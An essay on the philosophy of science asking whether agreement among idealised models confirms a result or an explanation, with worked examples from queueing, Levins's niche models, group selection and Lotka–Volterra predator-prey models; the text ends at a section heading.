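# Whether agreement among idealised models confirms an explanation in science

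## Idealised models and what their agreement might support

Robustness analysis is the practice of changing a model's assumptions to see whether its result survives. Scientists often find that several simplified models of one phenomenon yield the same result, even though each model is known to be false in some ways. Lehtinen (2026) observes in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that scientists routinely trust a result more when it persists under different assumptions. Since 1966, when the biologist Richard Levins wrote of truth as "the intersection of independent lies", philosophers of science have disagreed about whether they should.

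### Why modellers assume what they know to be false

A scientific model is a simplified stand-in for some part of the world, which philosophers call the model's target system. Standard examples include the billiard-ball model of a gas, the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and their prey, and the scale model of a bridge (Frigg and Hartmann 2025, *Models in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The scale model is a physical object, but most of the models in this dispute are sets of assumptions, written as equations or a computer program, from which a modeller works out consequences.

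Some of those assumptions are idealisations, meaning that the modeller knows they are false of the target system. Physicists model point masses on frictionless planes, and economists model markets with omniscient buyers. Idealising differs from omitting details because it introduces something false. Treating each planet in the solar system as a perfect sphere is an idealisation, whereas giving the planets' positions without their geology is only an omission.

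Modellers distort partly to isolate what they want to study, as when they leave out friction to learn how a puck moves when nothing slows it down. Often, though, they distort only because nobody could solve the equations otherwise. An assumption made for that reason alone is a tractability assumption. In *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) describe such assumptions as a "necessary evil", usually without any clear causal interpretation.

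One way to justify drawing conclusions about real ice from a model without friction is to treat the idealisation as a limit, an approach Frigg and Hartmann credit to Laymon. If a puck's motion comes steadily closer to the frictionless motion as the ice gets smoother, conclusions about the ideal case hold approximately for smooth real ice. This condition fails for some systems, which behave differently at the limit than they do anywhere near it. Another approach, called de-idealisation, is to remove a model's distortions one at a time and check that the result still holds. Economists can rarely do this. Thoma (2012), in *On the Robustness of Economic Models*, repeats Julian Reiss's point that most economic models are too sensitive to changes in their assumptions to survive enough de-idealisation. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the standard account of de-idealisation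 has itself become too idealised, and that modellers may have other ways to justify inferences about the world.

Fuller (2025) describes the worry that nobody can tell whether a result comes from a model's realistic assumptions or depends on one of the unrealistic ones. Robustness analysis responds to this worry by replacing a false assumption with a different false one and checking whether the result still holds. This looks easier than replacing the false assumption with a true one.

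### A direction without a number

Many idealised models are useless for forecasting quantities and still yield something definite. Take a supermarket that closes one of its tills. Suppose that customers reach the tills at an average rate of λ per minute and spread themselves at random over n open tills, and that each cashier serves μ customers per minute on average. If arrivals and service times both vary in the simplest random way that queueing theory allows, the average time W that a customer spends at the till, queueing and paying together, is

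W = 1/(μ − λ/n)

as long as λ/n is smaller than μ. Closing a till lowers n. That raises λ/n, which shrinks the denominator, so W goes up.

The size of the rise depends on how often customers arrive. With invented figures of μ = 1 and λ = 2.4, going from four tills to three doubles the average time from 2.5 minutes to 5. On a quiet day with λ = 1.2, the same closure raises it from about 1.4 minutes to about 1.7. Someone who has never counted the customers can predict that the average time will rise, but not by how much. Results in science often have this form. Lehtinen's main example is the Volterra principle from ecology, according to which a poison that kills both predators and prey leaves more prey and fewer predators. The principle depends on the signs of the two species' effects on each other, so applying it doesn't require measuring either population.

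Frigg and Hartmann note that very simple "toy" models usually predict badly and seem to serve other goals. This makes testing difficult, since a model that makes no numerical forecasts can't be tested by comparing forecasts with observations. In *Explanatory Models Versus Predictive Models*, Bokulich draws on the study of landforms to argue that robustness analysis is central to testing highly idealised models built to explain.

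### Core, auxiliaries and the robust theorem

The core of a family of models, C, is the set of assumptions that all its members share and that describe the mechanism the modeller believes to be real. In the supermarket example, the core is that customers arrive at irregular times and that each till serves one customer at a time, so having fewer tills leaves more work for each. Any other assumption that the derivation needs is an auxiliary assumption, such as that service times follow a particular random pattern or that shoppers choose a till at random and never switch. The assumption about service times is also a tractability assumption, because its only purpose is to make the mathematics easy.

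If the auxiliary assumptions are changed so that every customer takes exactly one minute to serve, the formula is different and the busy-day figures become 1.75 minutes before the closure and 3 after it. If shoppers instead form one line that feeds all the tills, closing a till still raises the average time. "Closing a till lengthens the average time" is therefore a robust result, R, which follows from several models with different auxiliary assumptions. Philosophers call this derivational robustness, to distinguish it from agreement among several experiments, such as closing tills in five shops and timing the customers.

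Houkes and colleagues classify robustness analyses by what the modeller changes. Parameter analysis changes the numbers, as in the move from the busy day to the quiet one. Structural analysis changes assumptions such as the pattern of service times. Representational analysis changes the whole technique, for instance by replacing the equations with a simulation that follows each shopper to the exit.

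A modeller may go on from a robust result to a robust theorem, the conditional claim "other things equal, if the core holds, the result follows". To do this, the modeller must work out which of the shared features produce the result, which is easy to get wrong. All the supermarket models so far assume that as many people shop after the closure as before it. This assumption is not part of the mechanism and may well be false. If a quarter of the busy-day shoppers see the closed till and go elsewhere, λ drops from 2.4 to 1.8, and in the original model the average time stays at exactly 2.5 minutes. The preprint *Derivational Robustness and Independence* analyses cases of this kind, in which two versions of an assumption have a common component. Deriving the result from both versions shows that it does not depend on the parts that differ, but it may still depend on the common part.

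A defender of the theorem can rightly reply that its "other things equal" condition already excludes cases where shoppers leave. But then the theorem does not apply to any shop where shoppers react to queues, which is probably most shops.

### Three claims that agreement might support

When several models agree, someone might take the agreement to support any of these:

- **The implication claim:** the core implies the result, other things equal.
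- **The occurrence claim:** the result occurs in the target system.
- **The explanation claim:** the core is why the result occurs there.

Suppose the shop closed a till last Saturday and the average time at the tills went up. Even if the robust theorem is true, the times may have gone up because the card readers broke down at noon, while so few people were shopping that the missing till made no noticeable difference. The implication claim and the occurrence claim would then both be true, but the explanation claim would be false.

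Lehtinen discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, in which people with only a mild preference for neighbours of their own group end up in segregated neighbourhoods. Real cities were segregated, but institutional racism in city planning already provided an independent explanation when Schelling introduced the model. If either factor was enough by itself, segregation had two sufficient causes. Deriving segregation again from a differently shaped board would not settle how much each contributed.

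Of the three claims, only the explanation claim explains something actual. The implication claim, combined with a core that might be true somewhere, gives at most a "how-possibly explanation", an account of what could produce the phenomenon.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing these claims, which the vocabulary makes easy to do. Fuller (2022), in *Robustness and Replication*, sets out the usual reasoning in steps. First, models with a shared core and different idealisations yield a shared result. This is supposed to show that the core is responsible for the result. If observers then find the result in the world, the observation is supposed to confirm the core. "Responsible" in the middle step concerns what produces the result in the models, but by the end of the argument a reader can easily take it to concern what produces the result in the city or the shop. In this version, the claim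 that the result occurs in the world rests on observation, not on the models' agreement. Levins's phrase suggests the bolder claim that agreement could itself be a reason to believe the result is true of the world.

Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that robustness analysis on its own cannot confirm an explanation. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, deny that it is empirical confirmation in any straightforward sense. They hold that it guards against errors caused by particular false assumptions, and that it confirms claims about which components of a model are crucial to its conclusions. Showing that agreement among models does not establish what actually occurs does not count against this more modest position.

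### Raising a probability and making it high

"Confirm" is also ambiguous. Evidence confirms a hypothesis incrementally if it raises the hypothesis's probability, even slightly. Maher notes in *Confirmation Theory* that many theorists use the word in this sense. Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if the hypothesis's probability given the evidence is high, which often means above one half, though some authors require more.

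Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and its odds form is the easiest to work with. The odds of a hypothesis H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

where E is the evidence. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. (Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, calls the terminology unfortunate: the "likelihood" of H is the probability of the evidence given H, and not the probability of H.) To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

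Evidence can strongly confirm a hypothesis in the incremental sense without confirming it in the absolute sense. Crupi illustrates this with a rare disease in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation*. In a version with made-up numbers, one person in a thousand has the disease, and a test detects 99 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.05, or 19.8, and raises the probability of disease from 0.1 per cent to just under 2 per cent. This is strong incremental confirmation, but the patient is still almost certainly healthy.

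Crupi quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called the distinction between incremental confirmation (rising confidence) and absolute confirmation (high confidence) "extremely fundamental" and yet "sometimes unnoticed". *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that failing to make this distinction has caused considerable confusion in the literature on agreeing models. Lehtinen claims only that robustness provides incremental confirmation, and grants that the critics would be right if anyone claimed it provides absolute confirmation.

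### Three models and one hypothesis

Suppose that a modeller has three models that might yield a result R. Let the hypothesis under test, H, be the occurrence claim that R is true of the target system. The hypothesis cannot be that one of the models is true, because the modeller knows that each is false and would have to give it probability zero. Using invented numbers, suppose that H has probability 0.3 before anyone has derived anything from the models, and that each model yields R with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false.

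The old odds of H are 3 to 7 (0.3/0.7). One model that yields R has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it raises the odds to 6 to 7, a probability of about 0.46. If the models are independent, meaning that once we know whether H is true, learning one model's result doesn't change the probability of another's, then each further model that yields R also doubles the odds. A second raises them to 12 to 7 and a third to 24 to 7, a probability of about 0.77.

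Now suppose that the three models are bound to agree, perhaps because they are one model in three notations. The chance that all of them yield R is then the same as the chance that one does, which is 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is therefore still 2, and the probability of H rises only to 0.46. This confirms H incrementally but not absolutely, because the probability rises but stays below one half, whereas the independent models raised it well above one half.

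A modeller will often not know which of these situations applies. The last column below is for someone who initially thinks the models are equally likely to be independent or bound to agree.

| Models that all yield R | Independent | Bound to agree | Even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

This modeller is less confident in H after ten models agree than after three, because unbroken agreement is a sign that the models could not have disagreed. As that sign gets stronger, the extra models provide less support for H. Houkes and colleagues say of agreement across modelling frameworks that "there is no strength in numbers here per se", and the table supports their claim for anyone who doubts that the models are independent.

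Real families of models are uncomfortably close to the middle column. A modeller who varies the numbers keeps the structure fixed, one who varies the structure usually keeps some of the tractability assumptions, and everyone keeps the core. After seeing the supermarket result with random service times, few people would be surprised to get it with constant ones. This dependence is a problem for Bayesian accounts, which, as Harris (2025) notes in *Robustness Reexamined*, have typically used probabilistic independence to express how diverse the evidence is. Thoma points out that not every argument for robustness treats models as witnesses. Another argument is that varying the assumptions shows that particular falsehoods do not matter to the result, and what counts is how many of the falsehoods the modeller has varied. She rejects both arguments in the case of economics, but they need separate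 answers.

The calculation also assumed the figures 0.8 and 0.4, and the models' agreement supports H only because these figures differ. Had both been 0.8, the likelihood ratio would have been 1, and a thousand independent models would have left the probability of H at 0.3. A thermometer is more likely to read 30 degrees when the room is at 30 degrees, because the room heats the mercury. But nothing that happens in a supermarket affects the formula 1/(μ − λ/n), which would give longer times after a closure even if every real queue in the country had got shorter. The argument therefore needs a reason why a false model should be more likely to yield a result when that result is true of the world.

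## 1966 to 1993: Levins's proposal and the first objections

Levins reasoned that if several models share one sound biological assumption and are false in different ways, a result they all yield probably comes from that assumption. He was writing for biologists who had to simplify their models.

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) described a divided field. Population geneticists tracked the genes of one species at a time and usually assumed a constant environment. Population ecologists followed several species through changing conditions but treated each as genetically uniform, which left out evolution. Evidence was growing that evolution and changes in population size happen on similar timescales, so biologists needed to study them together. Levins considered building a single faithful model and guessed that it might take 100 simultaneous partial differential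 equations. It would need hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. The computers of the day could not solve the equations, and a solution would have been too complicated for anyone to understand.

Levins argued that biologists cannot maximise generality, realism and precision in the same model. Many fishery biologists gave up generality and measured one population closely enough to forecast its numbers. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, hoping that their errors would cancel out or be small. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They often worked with graphs, assuming only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and their predictions were comparisons, for example between tropical and temperate species.

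Even models as loose as these contain artificial assumptions. Map readers know that the colours are arbitrary and that a microscope would show only paper fibres, but it is harder to tell which features of a mathematical model to ignore. Levins therefore proposed treating the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, the modeller has a "robust theorem", relatively free of the details of any single model.

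This is the context of his phrase about independent lies. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* compares it to the old advice that left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers should find the truth where the papers' lies intersected. On that essay's reading, Levins was not offering a method that guarantees truth. But the 1966 article sometimes makes stronger claims. Levins wrote that one fragile result "cannot be asserted as a biological fact", which suggests that biologists can assert a robust one.

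### Broad niches from three models

Levins's main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches and tend towards polymorphism. A species' niche is, roughly, the range of conditions in which it does well, and a polymorphic species has several distinct forms.

In his first model, each form has two fitness values, one for each of two environments. For example, an insect's surroundings might be wet three fifths of the time and dry the rest. With invented numbers, a wet specialist multiplies by 1.8 per generation in wet conditions and by 0.2 in dry ones, a dry specialist does the reverse, and an intermediate form multiplies by 0.7 in both. W₁ and W₂ are a population's average fitness in wet and in dry conditions. If every insect passes through many wet and dry patches, the population grows at the weighted average 0.6 × W₁ + 0.4 × W₂. If instead whole generations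 are wet or dry, growth in one generation multiplies growth in the next, and the typical rate is W₁^0.6 × W₂^0.4.

| Population | Wet and dry patches | Wet and dry generations |
|---|---|---|
| Wet specialists only | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Dry specialists only | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Half of each | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intermediate form only | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Wet specialists do best when wet and dry conditions occur in separate patches. When conditions change between generations instead, they die out, because three wet generations and two dry ones multiply their numbers by 1.8³ × 0.2², or about 0.23. A population that keeps an even mix of specialists holds steady. So uncertainty favours a mixture of forms, while an environment that is varied but predictable favours specialists. If wet and dry conditions were similar enough for the intermediate form to multiply by 1.4 in both, it would do best under either arrangement.

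The second model replaces the two environments with a continuous range, such as every possible level of rainfall. The population has a fixed total of fitness to spread over that range. In a patchy environment, it does best by putting the whole total on the most common conditions. If conditions change between generations, the best plan is to spread the total in proportion to how often each condition occurs, so a more variable environment favours a broader niche. This model does not include separate forms, but a mixture of forms is best if the range is wider than any single form can cover.

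Neither model covers whether inheritance would let a species reach the best mixture, so the third adds a gene with two variants. Individuals can have one of three genotypes, and the rules of inheritance limit the mixtures that a population can have. When each individual lives in only one of the two environments, and both are common enough, selection can favour a mixture of forms. This result supports the theorem less firmly than the other two models do. Levins's graph for one such case shows two gene frequencies that selection favours, one for a mixture and one for specialists.

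Levins thought the agreement between the first two models was impressive because they differ so much. The first has two separate environments and the second has a continuum. In the first, a form that does well in one environment may do fairly well in a similar one, whereas in the second, fitness in one environment contributes nothing in any other. But all three models share the decisive step of multiplying fitness across the alternatives when the environment is uncertain. With the invented numbers above, the first two models become the same calculation. The wet and dry fitness of any mixture of the two specialists add up to 2, so the population has a fixed total to divide. The best mixture has five wet specialists for every three dry ones. Its fitness is 1.2 in wet generations and 0.8 in dry ones, a 60:40 split, which is also the best split in the second model.

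The overlap doesn't damage the theorem, because numbers do multiply from one generation to the next. But it means the theorem's credibility comes mostly from that shared step, and rather little from having three models.

Levins also described an agreement that he did not trust. In the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

x is the size of the population, K is the size that the environment can support, and r is the rate of growth without crowding. Biologists can derive from this equation that a high r leads to a smaller average population, and Egbert Leigh had shown that the same holds in a model of many predators and prey that has no K at all. Levins traced both results to a side effect of the way the models use r. A high r makes a population grow faster when it is below its limit, but it also makes it crash faster when it is above. Nobody had intended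 r to describe crashes, and real crashes may not work that way.

The result can also reverse if outside predators remove animals at a rate px. If K is constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K at 1,000 and p at 0.25, doubling r from 0.5 to 1 raises the population from 500 to 750. So Levins knew in 1966 that two models can agree because they share an artefact. He found this artefact by working out why the models agreed, since comparing their results would not have revealed it.

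### From models to means of detection

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, extended Levins's idea far beyond models. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he used "robustness" for whatever stays the same across several independent ways of finding it. People who see and touch a table detect one object through two senses. Psychologists check whether different tests rank the same people in the same order, and experimenters look for one relationship by different procedures. Wimsatt treats deriving a result from different assumptions as another case of robustness. In each case, he says, the investigator should also find out where the agreement stops and explain why.

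He supported this with simple reliability theory, which shows that longer derivations are more likely to contain an error and that having several independent derivations reduces the risk that all of them fail. If each step in a derivation has a 5 per cent chance of containing an error, independently of the others, a ten-step derivation is free of error with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. It therefore has about a 0.4 chance of failing. The chance that three such derivations all fail, if they are independent, is 0.4³, or about 0.064.

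The calculation assumes that one successful derivation is enough to establish the result. That makes sense when the possible failures are slips in algebra. But a modeller who uses an idealised model knows that at least one of its assumptions is false, so as a proof about the world the derivation fails with probability 1. The probability that three such derivations all fail is 1³, or 1. A microscope, by contrast, can work well without being perfect. Wimsatt's general definition covers both microscopes and models, but his argument about reliability applies much better to microscopes.

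Wimsatt also gave the dispute its most important warning, that all these procedures need at least partial independence and that investigators who wrongly assume it get an "illusory" robustness. He thought even the best investigators could miss such mistakes for a long time. One of his examples was the use of IQ scales to measure intelligence, but he examined a case from evolutionary biology in more detail.

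### Twelve models of group selection

In group selection, groups with some trait survive or multiply more than groups without it, so the trait can spread even if it is bad for the individuals that carry it. By the 1970s most leading evolutionary theorists doubted that this mattered much, and the mathematical models seemed to support them. In almost all the models, group selection had significant effects only under extreme conditions that should be rare in nature. Most of the models' simplifying assumptions differed, and the people who built them included both sympathisers and sceptics. This looked like the kind of agreement Levins had recommended.

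The biologist Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles by breeding from large groups in some lines and small groups in others. After nine rounds, groups in the lines selected for large size averaged 178 beetles, compared with 20 in the lines selected for small size, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Wimsatt reports that group selection could overwhelm opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions, which no one had expected from the models.

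The surprise led Wade to re-examine twelve of the models in a review published in 1978, where he identified five widely shared assumptions. All five were biologically unrealistic, and each by itself made group selection look weak. One was that a single gene governs the trait, whereas Wade's beetles responded through several genes. Another was, in effect, that old groups blend together when new ones form, which averages away the differences that group selection depends on. A third was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how many new groups they produce, although differences in reproduction affect selection far more. The models also commonly assumed that group selection and individual selection act in opposite directions.

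All twelve models made at least three of the five assumptions, and five made all of them. This helps explain why nobody noticed. A theorist who replaced one assumption would probably have got the same result, because at least two others still biased the model towards it. The twelve models may not have shared any one assumption, so a search for what they had in common might have found nothing wrong.

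The models came from people who disagreed about group selection, but that didn't prevent the problem either. Wimsatt blamed their shared habit of seeing a group as a mere collection of individuals and oversimplifying the individuals' surroundings. Biologists could have this habit whether or not they wanted the theory to succeed.

Later experiments confirmed that selection among groups can be powerful. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes a study in which the leaf area of *Arabidopsis*, a common laboratory plant, responded to group selection but not to individual selection. In another study, William Muir selected laying hens by the performance of their whole cage. Mortality in the selected line fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth.

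Wimsatt concluded that the models had led biologists to a false belief about group selection. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, because in all of them a person decided which groups would breed. They show what group selection can do when imposed, but provide little evidence of how often it happens in nature. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that favour group selection: few migrants, small groups, close relatives within each group, and failed groups that leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. These conditions seem so rare that most biologists still think cooperation is unlikely to evolve through classical group selection, though the debate continues.

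The twelve models may therefore have been right that group selection is weak, but their agreement was poor evidence for it. Models with those assumptions would have made group selection look weak whether or not it was. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

### Three roads and a bridge

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober made the first thorough attack on Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). They rejected both the trade-off that had led him to build several models and the inference he drew when the models agreed.

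Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, sets out Orzack and Sober's case against Levins's trade-off. They counted a model as more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and as more realistic if it includes more variables known to matter. For example, the growth of a population N can be modelled as dN/dt = rN, where crowding has no effect, or as dN/dt = rN + aN², where crowding slows growth if a is negative. The second equation covers every case that the first does, since a can be zero, and it includes one more real factor, so it is more realistic without being less general.

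Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had denied only that anyone could maximise all three virtues together. Modellers can often improve a bad model in every respect, but as it gets better, a large gain in one respect starts to bring a loss in another. He added that for a biologist zero is not just another number, because each new factor is one more thing to look for and perhaps to exclude by experiment. Levins has the stronger argument, because his reason for building several models was practical, and adding terms to an equation does not help anyone measure them.

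The objection to robustness is harder to answer. Orzack and Sober distinguished three cases, which an example illustrates. A thief has left town, and the police have a list of three roads she might have taken, all of which cross the same bridge. Each road stands for a model, and the claim that she crossed the bridge stands for the shared result R.

- **One of the models is true.** If the police know that she took one of the three roads, they know that she crossed the bridge, even if they never find out which road it was.
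- **All of the models are false.** If they know that she took none of the three roads, the fact that all three cross the bridge tells them nothing about where she went.
- **Nobody knows whether any of the models is true.** Then how much the police can conclude depends on how probable the roads are.

Suppose that each road has a probability of 0.05. The thief can't have taken more than one, so the probability that she took one of them is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.15. The probability of R is then

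P(R) = 0.15 + 0.85 × P(R given that she took none of them)

The probability of R is therefore at least 0.15, but it could be as high as 1, depending on what she might have done instead of taking one of the three roads. A detective who already thought there was an even chance that she crossed the bridge has no reason to revise that estimate. If the police know that she took none of the three roads, the lower bound falls to zero, and adding a hundred more roads that she didn't take does not raise it.

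This argument limits how much agreement can prove, but agreement can still raise a probability. If the detective had not looked at the map and had thought each road had an even chance of crossing the bridge, finding that all three do would raise the probability of R by 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075, as long as nothing else changed. Agreement can therefore provide some incremental confirmation in the third case. It provides none in the second, which looks like the case that applies to idealised models.

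### Independence, data and econometrics

Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, argues that Orzack and Sober's real concern was how modellers could ensure that their models are independent. The detective story shows how difficult it is to define this independence. Models that contradict one another are not statistically independent, because learning that the thief took the north road reduces the probability of the south road to zero. Models that share a core are not independent either, since any doubt about the core affects all of them. Orzack and Sober complained that robustness "lacks proper definition", and Levins (1966) asked for models that differ in their simplifications without saying how much difference is enough or how anyone could check.

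They also worried that robustness seemed to offer a way to reach the truth without observation, an objection that other philosophers renewed in 2025. A theorist can derive the same result about beetles from twenty models without collecting any data, and if the models' agreement made the result more probable, she would have learned something about beetles from mathematics alone.

Models fitted to data can have similar problems. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had already argued in 1991 that robustness arguments in econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates relationships from statistics, are crude inductions. An econometrician might estimate how much a tobacco tax reduces smoking, first by assuming that smoking falls in a straight line as the tax goes up, and then by trying several kinds of curve. These versions are rival descriptions of one relationship, so at most one of them is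 right. If the tax reduces smoking in all of them, that is a reason to expect the same result in the right version only if the right version resembles the ones tried.

All five versions also use the same figures. If the government banned smoking in pubs in the year that it raised the tax, and none of the versions allows for the ban, all five estimates of the tax's effect may include some of the ban's effect. The economist's models could then agree because they share this error, even though she has plenty of data.

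### Levins's common core

In his 1993 reply, Levins said that Orzack and Sober had misunderstood the structure of his argument. They had treated each model as a single claim that is either true or false, whereas he thought of a model as having parts, some of which may be true. Let C be the core, which the modeller either believes or wants to test, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the parts that vary. If C together with any one of the V's implies a result R, then C implies R whenever at least one of the V's holds. If the V's cover all the admissible alternatives, C implies R without further conditions.

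The police don't know which road the thief took, but they have good evidence that she drove north, and every road north crosses the bridge. C is the claim that she drove north, the V's are the roads, and R is the claim that she crossed the bridge. If the police have listed every road north, C implies R. If they have listed most of them, Levins would say that C usually implies R, a result he called dull as mathematics but possibly good biology. With invented numbers, if the probability that she drove north is 0.6 and the listed roads account for 80 per cent of the ways she could have done so, the probability of R is at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

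This answers part of the objection. A model can be false as a whole while its core is true, so knowing that every model is false doesn't settle whether C is true. Levins also denied that he was trying to do without observation. Biologists rely on it when they choose a core, decide which variations are plausible and test predictions. Agreement adds the link from C to R, which is useful when nobody can prove that link in general. Michael Weisberg, who defended Levins in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), later put conditional claims of this kind at the centre of his own account. Plutynski's view is similarly modest. She thinks scientists would not stake their careers on a robust theorem, but have indirect or partial support for it if they can show that the models' false assumptions do no harm.

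The reply also explains how a false model could be informative about the world, which the probability calculations had not explained. If C is true and produces R both in the model and in nature, the model yields R for the same reason nature does.

The weak point is the requirement that the V's cover the alternatives. Levins said that modellers include a variable part either because it might hold in some cases or for convenience. His argument works well for the first kind, since the list might contain the truth. Convenient assumptions, however, are usually false everywhere. In the supermarket example, real service times are neither all equal nor random in exactly the way the formula requires. However many assumptions of this sort a modeller lists, the probability that one of them is true stays at zero, and so does the guarantee for R. To conclude anything about real shops, the modeller must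 assume that what held for the false assumptions also holds for the true ones that nobody has tried. Cartwright criticised this kind of induction.

Modellers can do better than a crude induction if they choose their false assumptions well. Levins's first niche model has two environments and his second has infinitely many, and many real environments are somewhere in between. If a result holds at both extremes, and there is reason to think that nothing odd happens between them, it should hold in the middle too. This argument would depend on where the models stand in relation to the truth, not on how many models agree. It would also need a separate reason to think that nothing odd happens in the middle, because agreement at the extremes does not show that.

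Group selection is a good test of the reply. By Levins's 1993 standard, the agreement of the twelve models was weak evidence, because every model made at least one of the five biased assumptions, and the V's fell far short of covering the alternatives. But nobody could have applied the standard before Wade's review, since the theorists hadn't noticed which alternatives were missing. Levins advised modellers to vary their assumptions as widely as possible, and these theorists may well have believed that they had. Bycroft is therefore right that the reply leaves the problem of independence unsolved. He thinks that a fallible form of robustness analysis, based on experimenters' practice, can confirm results and incorporate data, though it may be of limited use to modellers.

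Levins also claimed that when the variations are wide enough, the shared conclusions "depend on the constant part". His formal argument shows only that C is enough for R, and R might also follow without C. To show dependence, a modeller has to change C and see whether R disappears. Levins had done this in 1966, when he replaced the uncertain environment in his first two models with a varied but predictable one. When conditions differed enough, the broad niche gave way to specialists. This result is better evidence that uncertainty matters in the models than their agreement is.

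Even so, it is evidence about the models, and a real species with a broad niche may have it for some other reason.

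## 2006 to 2012: Weisberg's robust theorems and the predator and prey models

Orzack and Sober had objected to Levins's robust theorems on the ground that comparing models with one another cannot replace observing the world. In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Michael Weisberg tried to save the theorems. He agreed that the comparison confirms nothing by itself, but argued that it helps modellers find a conditional claim, and that the reason to believe this claim is the past success of the same kind of mathematics. His main example was the Volterra principle, that a poison which kills both predators and prey benefits the prey.

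### How a poison can help the prey

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently built the simplest model of predators and prey in the 1920s. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, the model consists of two equations:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The prey multiply at the rate α when there are no predators, and the predators die off at the rate γ when there are no prey. The product xy represents encounters between the two species, β sets how many prey die in those encounters, and δ sets how many new predators result. Some of these assumptions are plainly false. NIMBioS's *Predator-Prey Dynamics*, a guide from an American institute for mathematical biology, points out that food also limits prey numbers and that no predator can eat an unlimited amount.

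The populations are at equilibrium when neither is changing. Setting the second equation to zero and dividing by y gives x = γ/δ. Setting the first to zero and dividing by x gives y = α/β. The prey's growth rate α therefore affects only the equilibrium number of predators, and the predators' death rate γ affects only the equilibrium number of prey.

Populations that start away from this equilibrium cycle around it forever, but their averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium values. Dividing the first equation by x shows why, since the left side becomes the rate of change of the logarithm of x. The logarithm returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so α − βy must average zero, and y must average α/β. Dividing the second equation by y gives the average for the prey in the same way.

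Now suppose that a poison adds an extra death rate h to both species. The prey's growth rate falls to α − h and the predators' death rate rises to γ + h, so the new equilibrium is

x = (γ + h)/δ and y = (α − h)/β

With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, there are 25 prey and 10 predators at equilibrium before the poison. If the poison adds 0.2 to the death rate of both species, the equilibrium shifts to 35 prey and 8 predators. The predators die faster, so they need more prey to replace their losses, while fewer predators are enough to stop the slower-growing prey population from increasing.

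A poison that killed only predators would also raise the prey to 35 and leave the predators at 10. One that killed only prey would leave the prey at 25 and reduce the predators to 8. In this model, then, prey numbers rise only because the poison kills predators.

The next model corrects one of the false assumptions by giving the prey a carrying capacity, the limit K in the logistic equation. The prey's growth term becomes αx(1 − x/K), and the equilibrium number of predators becomes

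y = (α(1 − x/K) − h)/β

The formula for the prey stays the same. If K is 100, the poison still raises the prey from 25 to 35, and the predators fall from 7.5 to 4.5. The populations now spiral in towards the equilibrium instead of cycling endlessly, but the principle still holds.

### Weisberg's four steps

The first step in Weisberg's procedure is to look for a result that several different models share. He compared the two models above with a third, in which predators can get full, so that each one's catch levels off as prey become more common. In all three, he found that a general pesticide increases the number of prey relative to the number of predators.

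The second step is to find the common core that produces this result. Weisberg's answer, borrowed from the ecologist Joan Roughgarden, is that the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. In easy cases the core is the same piece of mathematics in every model, and a modeller can prove that it produces the result. If the models use different kinds of mathematics, theorists may have to rely on judgement and experience to decide whether the models' structures are relevantly similar.

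Next, the modeller states the link between the core and the result as a conditional and interprets it as a claim about real organisms. Here the robust theorem is that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators if growth and death rates control the two populations in Roughgarden's way. The theorem applies to any pair of species that meets this condition, whether sharks and cod or lynxes and hares.

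The last step is to test the theorem's limits by changing the situation and seeing when the link between core and result breaks. Weisberg counted the introduction of a carrying capacity as a test of this kind. Another is to increase the dose. With K at 100 and the other figures as before, the populations settle at these levels:

| Extra death rate | Prey | Predators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 7.5 |
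| 0.2 | 35 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0 |

At an extra death rate of 0.5, the predators die out. Any further poison only kills prey, and at 0.8 there are fewer prey than before spraying. So the "other things equal" clause has to exclude doses that wipe out the predators. Weisberg hoped that modellers could eventually replace that vague clause with a precise list of such conditions.

### Low-level confirmation

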